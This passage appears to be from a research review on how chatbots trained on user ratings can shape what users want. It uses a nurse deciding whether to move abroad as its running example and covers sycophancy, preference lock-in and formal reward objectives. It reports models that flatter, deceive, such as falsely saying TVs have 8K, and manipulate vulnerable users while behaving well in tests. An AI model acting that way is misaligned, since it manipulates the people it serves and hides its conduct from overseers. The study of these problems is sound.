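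This is the clearest public case of users' ratings helping to change a model that people relied on for personal advice. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

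### What has changed since

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when users' ratings were good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it planned to change its training methods and the standing instructions it gives the model.

Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, in a sample from March and April 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Anthropic then added training data on relationship guidance for newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved in other areas.

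Developers can therefore reduce sycophancy by looking for it and training against it. This means overruling some of what users reward in favor of the developer's own idea of good advice. Training against sycophancy also doesn't address every kind of influence. The "thinking partners" in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues shifted people's value priorities even though they weren't asked to take people's side, and they would probably have passed a test for flattery.

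### Are people's views becoming more alike?

If models learn from preferences that earlier models helped form, people might gradually come to want and believe similar things. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies this with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real use.

In the mathematical model, a group of users tries to estimate some unknown number. Each user gathers evidence and reports an opinion to a chatbot, which combines the opinions and sends the result back. Users treat the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The chatbot then collects their inflated confidence and sends that back too. The group settles on a false answer if:

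number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot > 1

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's reported belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.09, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. Each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by 0.81, so it fades and new evidence leads the group to the truth. With both at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so the recycled confidence grows by 21% with each round trip and eventually outweighs any new evidence.

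The nurse's question differs because it may have no true answer for the group to get wrong. But the double counting could still occur, because a developer who treats her thumbs-up as independent evidence of what people want is partly counting the chatbot's own influence.

The simulation used opinions instead of numbers. A hundred AI agents held views on four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an AI "authority" that had read all their views, then updated their own. On every topic, they converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the process can happen, but the agents were told to trust the authority and received no new evidence. People can also draw on friends, newspapers and their own experience.

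Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 real conversations from WildChat. They arranged the concepts from these conversations in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured the diversity of users' moral, political and religious concepts by how widely they were spread across it. Over the year, this diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.

The researchers then looked at the dates when WildChat switched to a newer version of either model. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could test. When they followed heavy users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a fall after the switches, but the fall was statistically significant in only two.

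The drops fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at some tasks, so people could use it for a narrower range of things. Everyone switched at once, so there was no comparison group on the old version. The measure also tracks what people typed about, and two users can discuss the same moral question while disagreeing completely. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's value rankings converged, though it involved only one conversation per person.

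### The part of the loop nobody has observed

Separate studies support most of the loop that began with the nurse's conversation:

| Step | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation changes what a person wants | Randomised trials of value priorities and interest in AI companionship | The shift in priorities faded within minutes, and the companionship effect took weeks of use |
| The change affects the person's rating | Cheng and colleagues: affirming advice changed judgements and earned higher ratings | People may have liked the agreement itself, whether or not it changed their minds |
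| Ratings change the model | The GPT-4o update | OpenAI changed several things at once |
| The new model influences the next person | Qiu and colleagues: diversity fell after version changes | The cause is unknown |

None of these studies directly shows this whole sequence happening: a chatbot gives people a new preference, their ratings carry it into training, and the next model promotes it. The GPT-4o update comes closest, but it shows training amplifying a liking for flattery that people had long before chatbots existed. The same thing could have happened even if ChatGPT had never changed anyone's preferences.

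Trends over time don't show whether training on users' ratings creates a feedback loop. In the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from around June 2025, close to the release of two new Claude models. A feedback loop could cause such a rise, but so could a change in who rates conversations, or users becoming more open about their problems. Better models could also cause it, since people would have fewer basic failures to complain about and personal conversations would make up more of the ratings. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has fallen from one generation of Claude to the next, so if there is a loop, something is limiting it.

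A developer could test directly whether a chatbot's influence on users carries into training through their ratings. It could randomly give some undecided users a chatbot that leans towards taking jobs abroad and others one that leans towards staying. A week later, both groups would rate the same new answers, and the developer would train a separate reward model on each group's ratings. If the first reward model scored encouragement to leave more highly than the second, the chatbots' influence would have entered the training signal. The developer could then train a chatbot with each reward model and see whether the two gave different advice to somebody like the nurse.

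## A formal comparison of which preferences to satisfy

Even if a developer could measure exactly how each possible reply would change what the nurse wants, they would still have to decide whether the chatbot should satisfy the preferences she had before the conversation, those she has after it, or those she would have had if she had never asked. Researchers have studied this choice with mathematical models, in which they can specify how preferences change and work out what an AI system would do under each option.

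### A game with a fixed, hidden preference

The best-known formal model of a helpful AI system does not address which preferences to satisfy. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The human knows what they want, and the robot starts with a range of possibilities and learns more by watching what the human does. Later papers, including *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), call this an assistance game.

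Because the human and the robot share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn what she values and she has a reason to teach it. In one example, they make office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. She makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot might infer from two paperclips that she mainly wants paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 0.52 × 90 = 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of her own items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

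Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call θ "static". It is drawn at random at the start, and the robot's actions can change the world but not θ. Ten years later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still defines the game with an objective that the human knows and the robot has to infer.

In the nurse's case, the model assumes that she knows what she wants and that the chatbot can't change it. The first assumption fails if she has not yet formed a preference. The second fails if the chatbot's praise for Melbourne makes her want to go. The chatbot would then mistake the enthusiasm it had produced for evidence of what she had wanted all along.

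### A model in which preferences can change

Two of the researchers behind assistance games, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, later helped to drop the second assumption. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduced the dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has four main parts:

- States: the situations a person can be in, such as undecided, living in Leeds or living in Melbourne.
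- Actions: what the AI system can do at each step.
- Reward functions: a whole family of them, one for each frame of mind (θ) the person could be in. Each one scores every possible step from that frame of mind.
- Transitions: the probability of each next state and next frame of mind, given the current ones and the AI system's action.

An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has one reward function, and actions change only the state. In a DR-MDP, an action can change both the person's situation and how she judges it. Her frame of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so the model does not distinguish learning about free flights home from coming to care less about family.

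Suppose the nurse now values staying in Leeds at 6 and moving to Melbourne at 4. These numbers are invented. The chatbot can say nothing, praise the career she would have in Melbourne, or praise life in Leeds. If it says nothing, her values will drift anyway, perhaps because she talks to friends who have moved abroad. Only the city she ends up in counts towards the score.

| The chatbot | Her values afterwards | Her choice | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences without influence | Score by resulting preferences |
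|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Leeds 5, Melbourne 6 | Melbourne | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Praises the career | Leeds 3, Melbourne 9 | Melbourne | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Praises Leeds | Leeds 8, Melbourne 3 | Leeds | 6 | 5 | 8 |

Each score is the value that one set of her preferences assigns to the city she chooses. For example, moving to Melbourne scores 4 under her initial preferences because she valued Melbourne at 4 points at the start.

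Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single way of behaving is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. The nurse's case is ambiguous because two of her four possible sets favour Leeds and the other two favour Melbourne.

### What each score rewards

Scoring by initial preferences rewards the chatbot for praising Leeds. Left alone, the nurse would have come to prefer Melbourne, so the chatbot earns its 6 points by preventing that change. A developer could create this incentive by recording what a user wants and then training a chatbot to satisfy those preferences over many months. People's preferences drift over such periods. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, some people's moral choices shifted within two weeks.

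Scoring the chatbot by her resulting preferences gives the highest score to praising the career, a slightly lower score to praising Leeds, and the lowest to saying nothing. The chatbot therefore gains by pushing her in either direction, as long as she ends up strongly attached to whatever she chooses. Carroll and other colleagues had found a similar incentive in recommender systems in 2022. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarizes it, these systems can gain by shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

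Another problem with this score is that it compares a 9 from one frame of mind with a 6 from another, but the Bradley-Terry formula recovers only the gaps between values within each. If the nurse's values after silence were 10 and 11 instead of 5 and 6, she would make the same choice, but silence would score 11 and beat both kinds of praise. The other two scores avoid this problem because each is calculated from a single set of preferences over all the outcomes.

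If the chatbot is scored by the preferences she would have had without influence, praise can't raise its score. But to calculate this score, the developer needs to know that her values would have drifted to 5 and 6, which nobody can observe once the chatbot has spoken. A randomised trial with an untreated group could estimate the average drift among similar people, but not hers. It is also unclear what "without influence" means for a chatbot. If it refused to discuss Melbourne, she might ask her sister or another chatbot, so the refusal would influence her too.

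Even with perfect knowledge, this score does not penalize the chatbot for praising the career, which could turn her mild preference into a passion. She moves to Melbourne whether the chatbot praises the career or says nothing, so both score 6. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express preferences about being influenced. A developer would have to include them in the reward functions, for instance by deducting a point if the nurse objects to being influenced.

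### The eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. Most of them add up a person's reward over every step of her history with the AI system, and differ in which frame of mind supplies the scores. Applied to the nurse, they give these results:

| Objective | Preferences used for scoring | What the chatbot should do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Praise the career | Rewards changing her if later scores rise enough |
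| Final reward | Those she has at the end, applied to every step | Praise the career | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Praise Leeds | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI system | Say nothing or praise the career | Gives up on helping her improve on that natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, but the system must leave their natural course unchanged | Say nothing | Rules out welcome influence too |
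| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the next step only | Whatever she likes best at that moment | Hides later costs |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Say nothing or praise the career | Often allows only inaction |

The weakness of real-time reward is clearest in an example about a man called Bob. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, he scores each step at 10 if it leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him a theory. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further theory at 100 and being left alone at −100. His total depends on how many steps the system plans for:

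| Steps | Leave him alone throughout | Show him theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

With three or more steps, converting Bob gives the higher total, although he would have hated the idea at the start. Under final reward, the system should convert him even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob judges it and gives it 100.

Maximizing real-time reward can even require something that a person opposes in every frame of mind. In another example, the person at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, he scores inaction at 25 and further influence at 20. He prefers inaction both before and after. But influencing him once and then leaving him alone yields 0 + 25 = 25 over two steps, while leaving him alone throughout yields 5 + 5 = 10. The system gets more reward by influencing him because he then scores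 everything higher.

Initial reward ignores later preferences, but it can still give an AI system a reason to change people, because sometimes a person's initial preferences can only be satisfied by changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If an AI system encourages him to become one, he will come to hate the life and score it at −10 per step. Under initial reward, the system should encourage him and keep doing so, however miserable he becomes. The same is true under natural shifts reward, because he would have kept his ambition without the system, and under privileged reward if somebody has declared the ambition correct.

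An AI can influence someone's preferences without persuading them, as in a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues describe. A player comes to enjoy whichever task she performs, either delivering onions to pots or plates of soup. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes delivering onions can earn more reward. A robot that maximizes real-time reward could block her way to the plates until she gives up and learns to like delivering onions. If she starts out liking only plate delivery, a robot that maximizes initial reward could stop her from ever delivering an onion, because she might come to enjoy it.

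Constrained real-time reward avoids all this by ruling out any behaviour that would change how the person's preferences develop. In most of the paper's examples, the AI can then only do nothing. The constraint would also rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, allows an AI system to influence a person if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as inaction. Among the options that meet this condition, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system could talk Taylor into either career, and the resulting cook and teacher would each prefer their own career. But every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

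The nurse's case is harder because her four possible sets of preferences disagree about whether Leeds is better than Melbourne. Praising Leeds fails the test because two of the sets favour the move she would make if the chatbot said nothing. Praising the career passes only because she ends up in the same city as she would if the chatbot said nothing. If being pushed lowers the score by even one point under her initial preferences, praising the career fails too, and the chatbot should say nothing.

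### Which objective does current training use?

Developers rarely choose among these objectives explicitly, but Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods resemble some of them. Training a recommender system to maximize clicks over time resembles maximizing real-time reward, because users click on what they want at that moment. Learning what a user wants and then training a chatbot to satisfy it over long simulated conversations resembles maximizing initial reward.

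Standard RLHF can resemble two objectives, depending on what counts as a step. If each word fragment is a step, it resembles final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading all of it. If each full answer is a step, it resembles myopic reward, because training considers only the score of the next answer. The preferences being satisfied are usually the annotators', so a model would gain by influencing them rather than the nurse. If the nurse gives the thumbs-up herself, the model is trained on the approval of the person it advises, and it would gain by influencing her.

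These comparisons require strong assumptions, including that the AI can infer a person's frame of mind from the situation. If these assumptions don't hold, Carroll and colleagues expect training to mix ratings from different people and moods arbitrarily, which would be harder to analyse but no safer.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) showed that language models trained on ratings from simulated users reliably learned to exploit that feedback through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a developer who tested such a model on typical users might find nothing wrong. Simulated users can't show whether real people's preferences would change, but the result makes the incentives in the formal examples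 harder to dismiss as theoretical.

### The same numbers with a different story

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100.

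These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might welcome a nudge for Diana. An objective that depends only on the numbers has to treat the two alike, so by their standards it will get at least one of them wrong. The nurse's table also fits more than one situation, because "praises the career" could mean flattering her until she loses interest in Leeds or showing her that she has underestimated herself.

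A developer could add the missing details to the model, such as whether the praise was true and whether she could easily ignore it. But someone would then have to decide which details make influence acceptable. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off. Developers can build systems that act only when the benefit is unambiguous, and so will often do nothing, or they can judge which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong.

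The paper uses simple, hand-made examples to show that each of the eight objectives can go wrong. It does not establish how often they would, or prove that every possible objective must fail. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends with changing preferences even without a theory of how to do it.

### Does short-sighted training remove the incentive?

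Some researchers have suggested making AI systems myopic, so that they consider only immediate reward and have no reason to cultivate future preferences. A system's horizon, the length of time it plans for, affects its influence on people's preferences in three ways.

A system with a short horizon can't learn some kinds of influence. If it takes ten conversations to turn the nurse against Leeds, a system that plans for one conversation won't discover how to do it. A short horizon can also make influence not worthwhile. Suppose that pushing her towards Melbourne annoys her, which loses 10 points once, but then raises the yearly score from 6 points to 9. The extra points total 9 after three years and 12 after four, so the push is worthwhile only over a horizon of at least four years.

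Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for simple cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change. A system that maximizes real-time reward has an incentive to cause the change if the average reward afterward would be higher than the best average without it, and if the system's planning horizon is long enough.

But a short horizon can also leave out the delayed harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users lose trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon keeps serving it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. A longer horizon, though, could reward the recommender for getting users addicted, so no single horizon removes every harmful incentive.

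It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, based on the predicted length of the whole viewing session. That prediction depends on the videos the system will recommend later. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a system can make it behave as if it were planning the whole session, if its predictions are accurate enough. A chatbot whose developer scored each reply by whether the user came back next month could have a similarly long horizon.

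*MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which the AI system optimizes only its next step, but an overseer scores that step partly by how good its later effects are likely to be, without waiting to see them. The system then has no incentive to control anything beyond the next step, although it may still exploit the score within that step.

This would remove any reward for preparing the nurse over several weeks, but not the reward for a single reply that changes her mind, if she scores it. Value priorities in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues shifted in a conversation of about five messages, so one conversation may be long enough to matter.

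### Is there a true preference underneath?

A defender of the static model could say that the nurse has one true set of preferences, and that 6 and 4, or 5 and 6, are imperfect measurements of it. This view resembles the discovered preference hypothesis. If it is right, the developer should correct the errors in those measurements instead of choosing between her earlier and later selves.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that anybody could make the correction. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate people's preferences from their biases. Asking instead what the nurse would want if she were fully informed, calm and impartial wouldn't help, because nobody can put her in that state. So even if a true preference exists, developers will have to work with measurements that seem to change.

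Another suggestion is to treat her frame of mind as part of the state, so that a single reward function covers every frame of mind. This doesn't settle which preferences to satisfy. If the function scores each moment by her current frame of mind, it is real-time reward, with the problems Bob illustrates. Otherwise, the developer still has to choose which frame of mind's scores to use. Carroll and colleagues prove that any DR-MDP can become an ordinary decision process once somebody has made that choice.

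The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise for people making their own decisions, which is to take a weighted average of their different selves' values. Suppose the nurse gives equal weight to her initial preferences and those she would develop without influence:

- Leeds: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5
- Melbourne: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.0

If we average her preferences, she should stay. But if her initial preferences get less than a third of the weight, she should go, so the answer depends on weights that somebody has to justify. Averaging also assumes that the preferences of her different selves can be measured on the same scale. And if the average includes the preferences that praise would create, a chatbot can influence the result by creating a self with stronger feelings.

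### Judging advice after the outcome

Part of the problem is that people rate advice before they know how it turns out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested having evaluators rate advice after they see a simulated outcome. To produce it, an AI model predicts what the user will do and what will happen next.

In the main experiment, chatbots advised simulated shoppers who could not see all the products' features. The researchers scored each purchase from the shopper's point of view. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest one cost $400 scored 0.8.

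Training the chatbot on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the true score below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, although neither did. Training with simulated hindsight raised both satisfaction and the true score, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions qualified. Liang and colleagues also found that this method improved results and satisfaction in a study with real people.

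Simulated hindsight could catch a chatbot that invented paid flights home for the nurse, because the simulated year in Melbourne would not include them. But Liang and colleagues assume that the user's underlying preferences stay fixed, so simulated hindsight would miss a change in what she values, as would a rating collected a month later. Final reward has the same weakness.

### Rules for how preferences may change

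In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond to Carroll and colleagues by arguing that influence is "neither bad nor avoidable". They think ParetoUD is too cautious to be useful, partly because inaction always satisfies it. But ParetoUD rejects inaction when another option is better for some versions of the person and worse for none, as in Taylor's case. Inaction always passes only the rule's other test, which is to be no worse than inaction. Their expectation that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice is more plausible.

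Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI system should try to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. Their model tracks her beliefs separately from her preferences, so it can distinguish news about flights from a change in how much she values family. It also divides preferences into layers, from short-term wants to lasting values. Two of the limits are:

- Inner coherence: the system must not cause too much conflict between the layers. The model adds up the conflict at each step, and the total must stay below a set tolerance.
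- Reflective endorsement: looking back with her final preferences, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.

The second limit would not constrain the chatbot in the nurse's example. If the chatbot says nothing, she values Melbourne at 6 and Leeds at 5, and goes to Melbourne. If it praises the career, she values Melbourne at 9 and Leeds at 3. If it praises Leeds, she values Leeds at 8 and Melbourne at 3. In each case she ends up in the city she prefers, so she has nothing to regret.

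Inner coherence could help if praise for the career conflicts with a lasting commitment to her family. But the chatbot could reduce the conflict by dropping the praise or by persuading her that family matters less. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, which would have to rule out that kind of persuasion. They offer the model as a sketch and have not tested it on people. Somebody would also still have to set the tolerances.

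Whoever sets them would be deciding for many people at once. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* extends the problem from one user to a population whose norms change, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with people's social ties and differences. A chatbot that holds the nurse to her initial preferences affects one move to Melbourne, but the same rule applied to millions of users could slow changes in a society's values.

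## Proposals to change what AI is aligned to

The eight formal objectives all aim to satisfy some set of preferences that a person has, had or could have. Other proposals replace or limit that target, and developers now publish long documents about what their models should serve. The proposals differ on what a chatbot should do when the nurse, still undecided about Melbourne, asks it, "What do I really want?"

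### What people would want if they knew more

In a 2004 essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should serve what people would want under better conditions. In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help Fred would give him box B.

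Yudkowsky extended this idea from boxes to everything people care about. According to *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025), the AI would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had more self-control.

Philosophers had proposed similar tests for what is good for a person. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton asked in 1986 what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual person. Railton's wording matters for advice because a nurse who knew everything about Melbourne would not need a trial visit, but she might still want her less informed self to make one.

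Under this proposal, the chatbot would predict what the nurse would want after learning the facts and thinking them over, and answer with that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe existing work on systems that aim at better-informed preferences. They suggest that future systems could also infer what people would come to want if they thought harder about their values.

Relevant facts can sometimes show what a person would want even when her exact weights are unknown. In the earlier calculation, the nurse prefers Melbourne only if she gives her career more than 0.57 of the total weight. If she learns about the paid flights home, Melbourne's family score rises from 3 to 6 and the threshold falls to 0.25. A chatbot that knows about the flights therefore needs only a rough idea of her weights to tell her that she would want to go.

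If there are no paid flights, the threshold stays at 0.57, and the answer depends on the weights she would settle on after reflection. If questions that start with her career would lead her to a weight of 0.62, and questions that start with her family would lead her to 0.52, she has two conflicting reflective preferences. The chatbot can get either answer by choosing which questions to ask first.

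J. David Velleman made a similar objection to Brandt in 1988. A person can learn the same facts from figures, stories or pictures, and these can affect her desires differently, so "what she would want if she knew the facts" may have no single answer. Brandt had tried to keep advisers out of the process by ruling out influence from anyone's prestige or from language that carries a judgement. A chatbot would struggle to meet that standard, since it has to choose its words and people tend to trust it. The "thinking partners" in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues shifted participants' priorities without ever telling them what to recommend.

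A defender of idealised preferences can reply that a chatbot should rely only on conclusions that a person would also reach with a different adviser. Yudkowsky's own proposal has a similar condition, that the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes converge. For a single person, the nurse could think the decision through several times, with the questions in different orders and with different advisers. If she chooses Melbourne every time, the chatbot can tell her so. Otherwise it should tell her that she has no settled answer yet.

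This is a good test if the advisers have different biases. But ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's priorities in the same direction, so the nurse could consult all three and mistake their shared bias for her own considered view. Her sister, or a colleague who has returned from Australia, would be a better check than a third chatbot.

Even a perfect test of this kind would leave some changes in values unexplained. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of somebody who practises an art form in order to appreciate it. Her preferences change, but the new ones are no better informed or more rational than the old ones. They also discuss adaptive preferences, which people have adjusted to fit their options or circumstances. If the nurse's family has always expected her to do the caring, she may want to stay in Leeds because she stopped considering anything else years ago. More facts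 about Melbourne might not change that, and the chatbot could not work out from the idea of a better-informed self whether she is committed to staying or has only settled for it.

### Norms for the job of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should be aligned to norms suited to its social role instead of to preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. The system would still need to learn what each user wants, much as a solicitor must ask what a client wants in a will. But the solicitor follows professional norms, rather than the client's wishes, in deciding how to ask and when to give a warning.

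They accept that learned rewards can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. For a general-purpose chatbot, they propose the ideal of a good assistant and suggest what it might involve:

- It does not presume to know what a person wants, or assume that a preference in one situation carries over to another.
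- It recognizes that some choices are hard and that a person may be unable to rank the options.
- It respects the values behind a person's requests and lets them develop, without manipulating or restricting them.
- It respects other people too, so it might try to talk an angry user out of hurting somebody.

If the nurse asked this assistant what she really wants, it would tell her that it doesn't know. It would help her make the most informed choice she can, without taking a position on which city is better. Cheng and colleagues describe similar alternatives to using AI as an oracle. They also point out that ancient oracles' ambiguous answers left people to do some of the interpreting, whereas a chatbot can remove that step.

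According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, RLHF already works partly in this way. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it suits their own lives. An annotator can judge whether a reply to the nurse is truthful without having any view about moving to Australia. This reduces the problem of constructed preferences but doesn't remove it, because annotators still have to decide what "helpful" means, and some may do so only when asked to judge an answer.

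The norms also don't have to follow the majority. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted short stories. Developers could still give copyright holders a veto, on the principle that nobody affected by a rule should have reasonable grounds to reject it. For harmful content, developers could give more weight to the people it would hurt most, who often know more about its effects.

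### Can an agreement escape the chatbot's influence?

The people who negotiate these norms would also use chatbots. In the study by Shi and colleagues, more people chose an AI for talking about personal issues after 28 days of personal conversations with ChatGPT. If such people later agreed that a good assistant should encourage users to confide in it, their agreement would look the same whether they had learned that confiding helps or a month of use had changed what they want from a listener.

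AI could influence the negotiation more directly, by helping people reach an agreement and then extending it to cases they never discussed. Juggins describes a proposal by the alignment researcher Jan Leike called simulated deliberative democracy. Small groups of randomly chosen people would discuss questions about values, with AI helping them understand the details. Developers would then train a model on recordings of these discussions to simulate new groups and answer millions of further questions.

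So far, developers have mostly consulted people rather than negotiated with them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, and the company changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. But surveys elicit preferences too. Many respondents had probably never thought about how a chatbot should handle a contested question before, so some of the agreement could consist of constructed preferences or non-attitudes. OpenAI also decided which changes to adopt, and Juggins argues that whoever controls the process that sets the target holds the power.

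Still, a negotiated norm has some protection from a chatbot's influence that the nurse's evening conversation lacks. The parties decide in advance, for other people as well as themselves, and must give reasons to opponents who can challenge them. To control the result, a chatbot would have to push groups with conflicting interests in the same direction, which is harder than encouraging one tired person to move. If the norms limit how chatbots influence their users, they also protect the people who take part in the next negotiation.

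Role-based norms therefore seem likely to weaken the loop rather than remove it. To measure how much influence remains, researchers could ask similar groups to negotiate the same norm, some without AI and others with assistants that lean in different directions, and then compare the agreements.

Even with agreement, the assistant would also have to judge which changes in people's values are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want it to allow acceptable changes, but they admit it isn't obvious how to tell them from unacceptable ones.

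### Managing how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment* takes on that question. Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on how. They begin by dividing preferences into four layers, which can pull a person in different directions:

| Layer | What it contains | What it might be for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term wants | Comfort, pleasure and relief | To stop worrying about the decision tonight |
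| Instrumental goals | Means to a further end | To get a more senior post |
| Identity | Lasting commitments and a sense of who one is | To be a daughter who is there for her mother |
| Values | Broad principles that change slowly | Achievement and care for others |

The model comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system within bounds, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. At each step, it tracks the state of the world and the person's beliefs and layered preferences. The next step depends on all three, the AI's action, and the "interaction structure", meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks questions.

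Separating the last two helps to assign responsibility. The chatbot may have learned in training to praise the Melbourne job because praise earned high ratings, whereas a designer would have added a box reading "Ready to decide?" to the end of every conversation. Either could push the nurse towards a decision, but a developer would need to fix them in different ways.

The system tries to improve the person's well-being as it estimates it, subject to five conditions:

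| Condition | What it requires | How developers might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers stays below a limit | How differently the layers would rank her options |
| Reflective endorsement | She does not reject what happened when she looks back | Her dissatisfaction, judged by her final preferences |
| Bounded influence | The system does not change her preferences too much or too fast | The distance between her preferences with the system and under a baseline |
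| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences do not grow | The accuracy of her beliefs and forecasts |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain her preferences are, the more the system keeps her options open | How much control her actions give her over what happens next |

Kanwal and Tran do not script a chatbot's replies, but these conditions suggest that one would ask the nurse which layer her wish to leave comes from, since wanting relief from a bad week is different from wanting another kind of career. It would also correct any mistaken beliefs she had about the job. If she were still torn, it might suggest asking the hospital for more time, or taking unpaid leave instead of resigning.

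### What two of the conditions would allow

The limit on influence compares the nurse's preferences with how they would have developed under a baseline. Suppose her career weight starts at 0.40 and that, under the baseline, it would drift to 0.42 after a week and 0.44 after two. With the chatbot, it rises to 0.50 and then to 0.54. The weekly differences are:

- Week 1: 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08
- Week 2: 0.54 − 0.44 = 0.10

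The total influence is 0.18, which is within a budget of 0.20 but over a budget of 0.15. A second limit, on each week's difference, prevents the chatbot from using up the budget all at once.

The formula can miss large changes because it compares average preferences. For example, a chatbot could pick a side at random and either raise her career weight from 0.40 to 0.60 or cut it to 0.20. If the baseline stays at 0.40, the average difference is zero, so the chatbot uses none of its budget even though it always changes her career weight by 0.20. Developers could fix this by comparing the full range of outcomes rather than the average.

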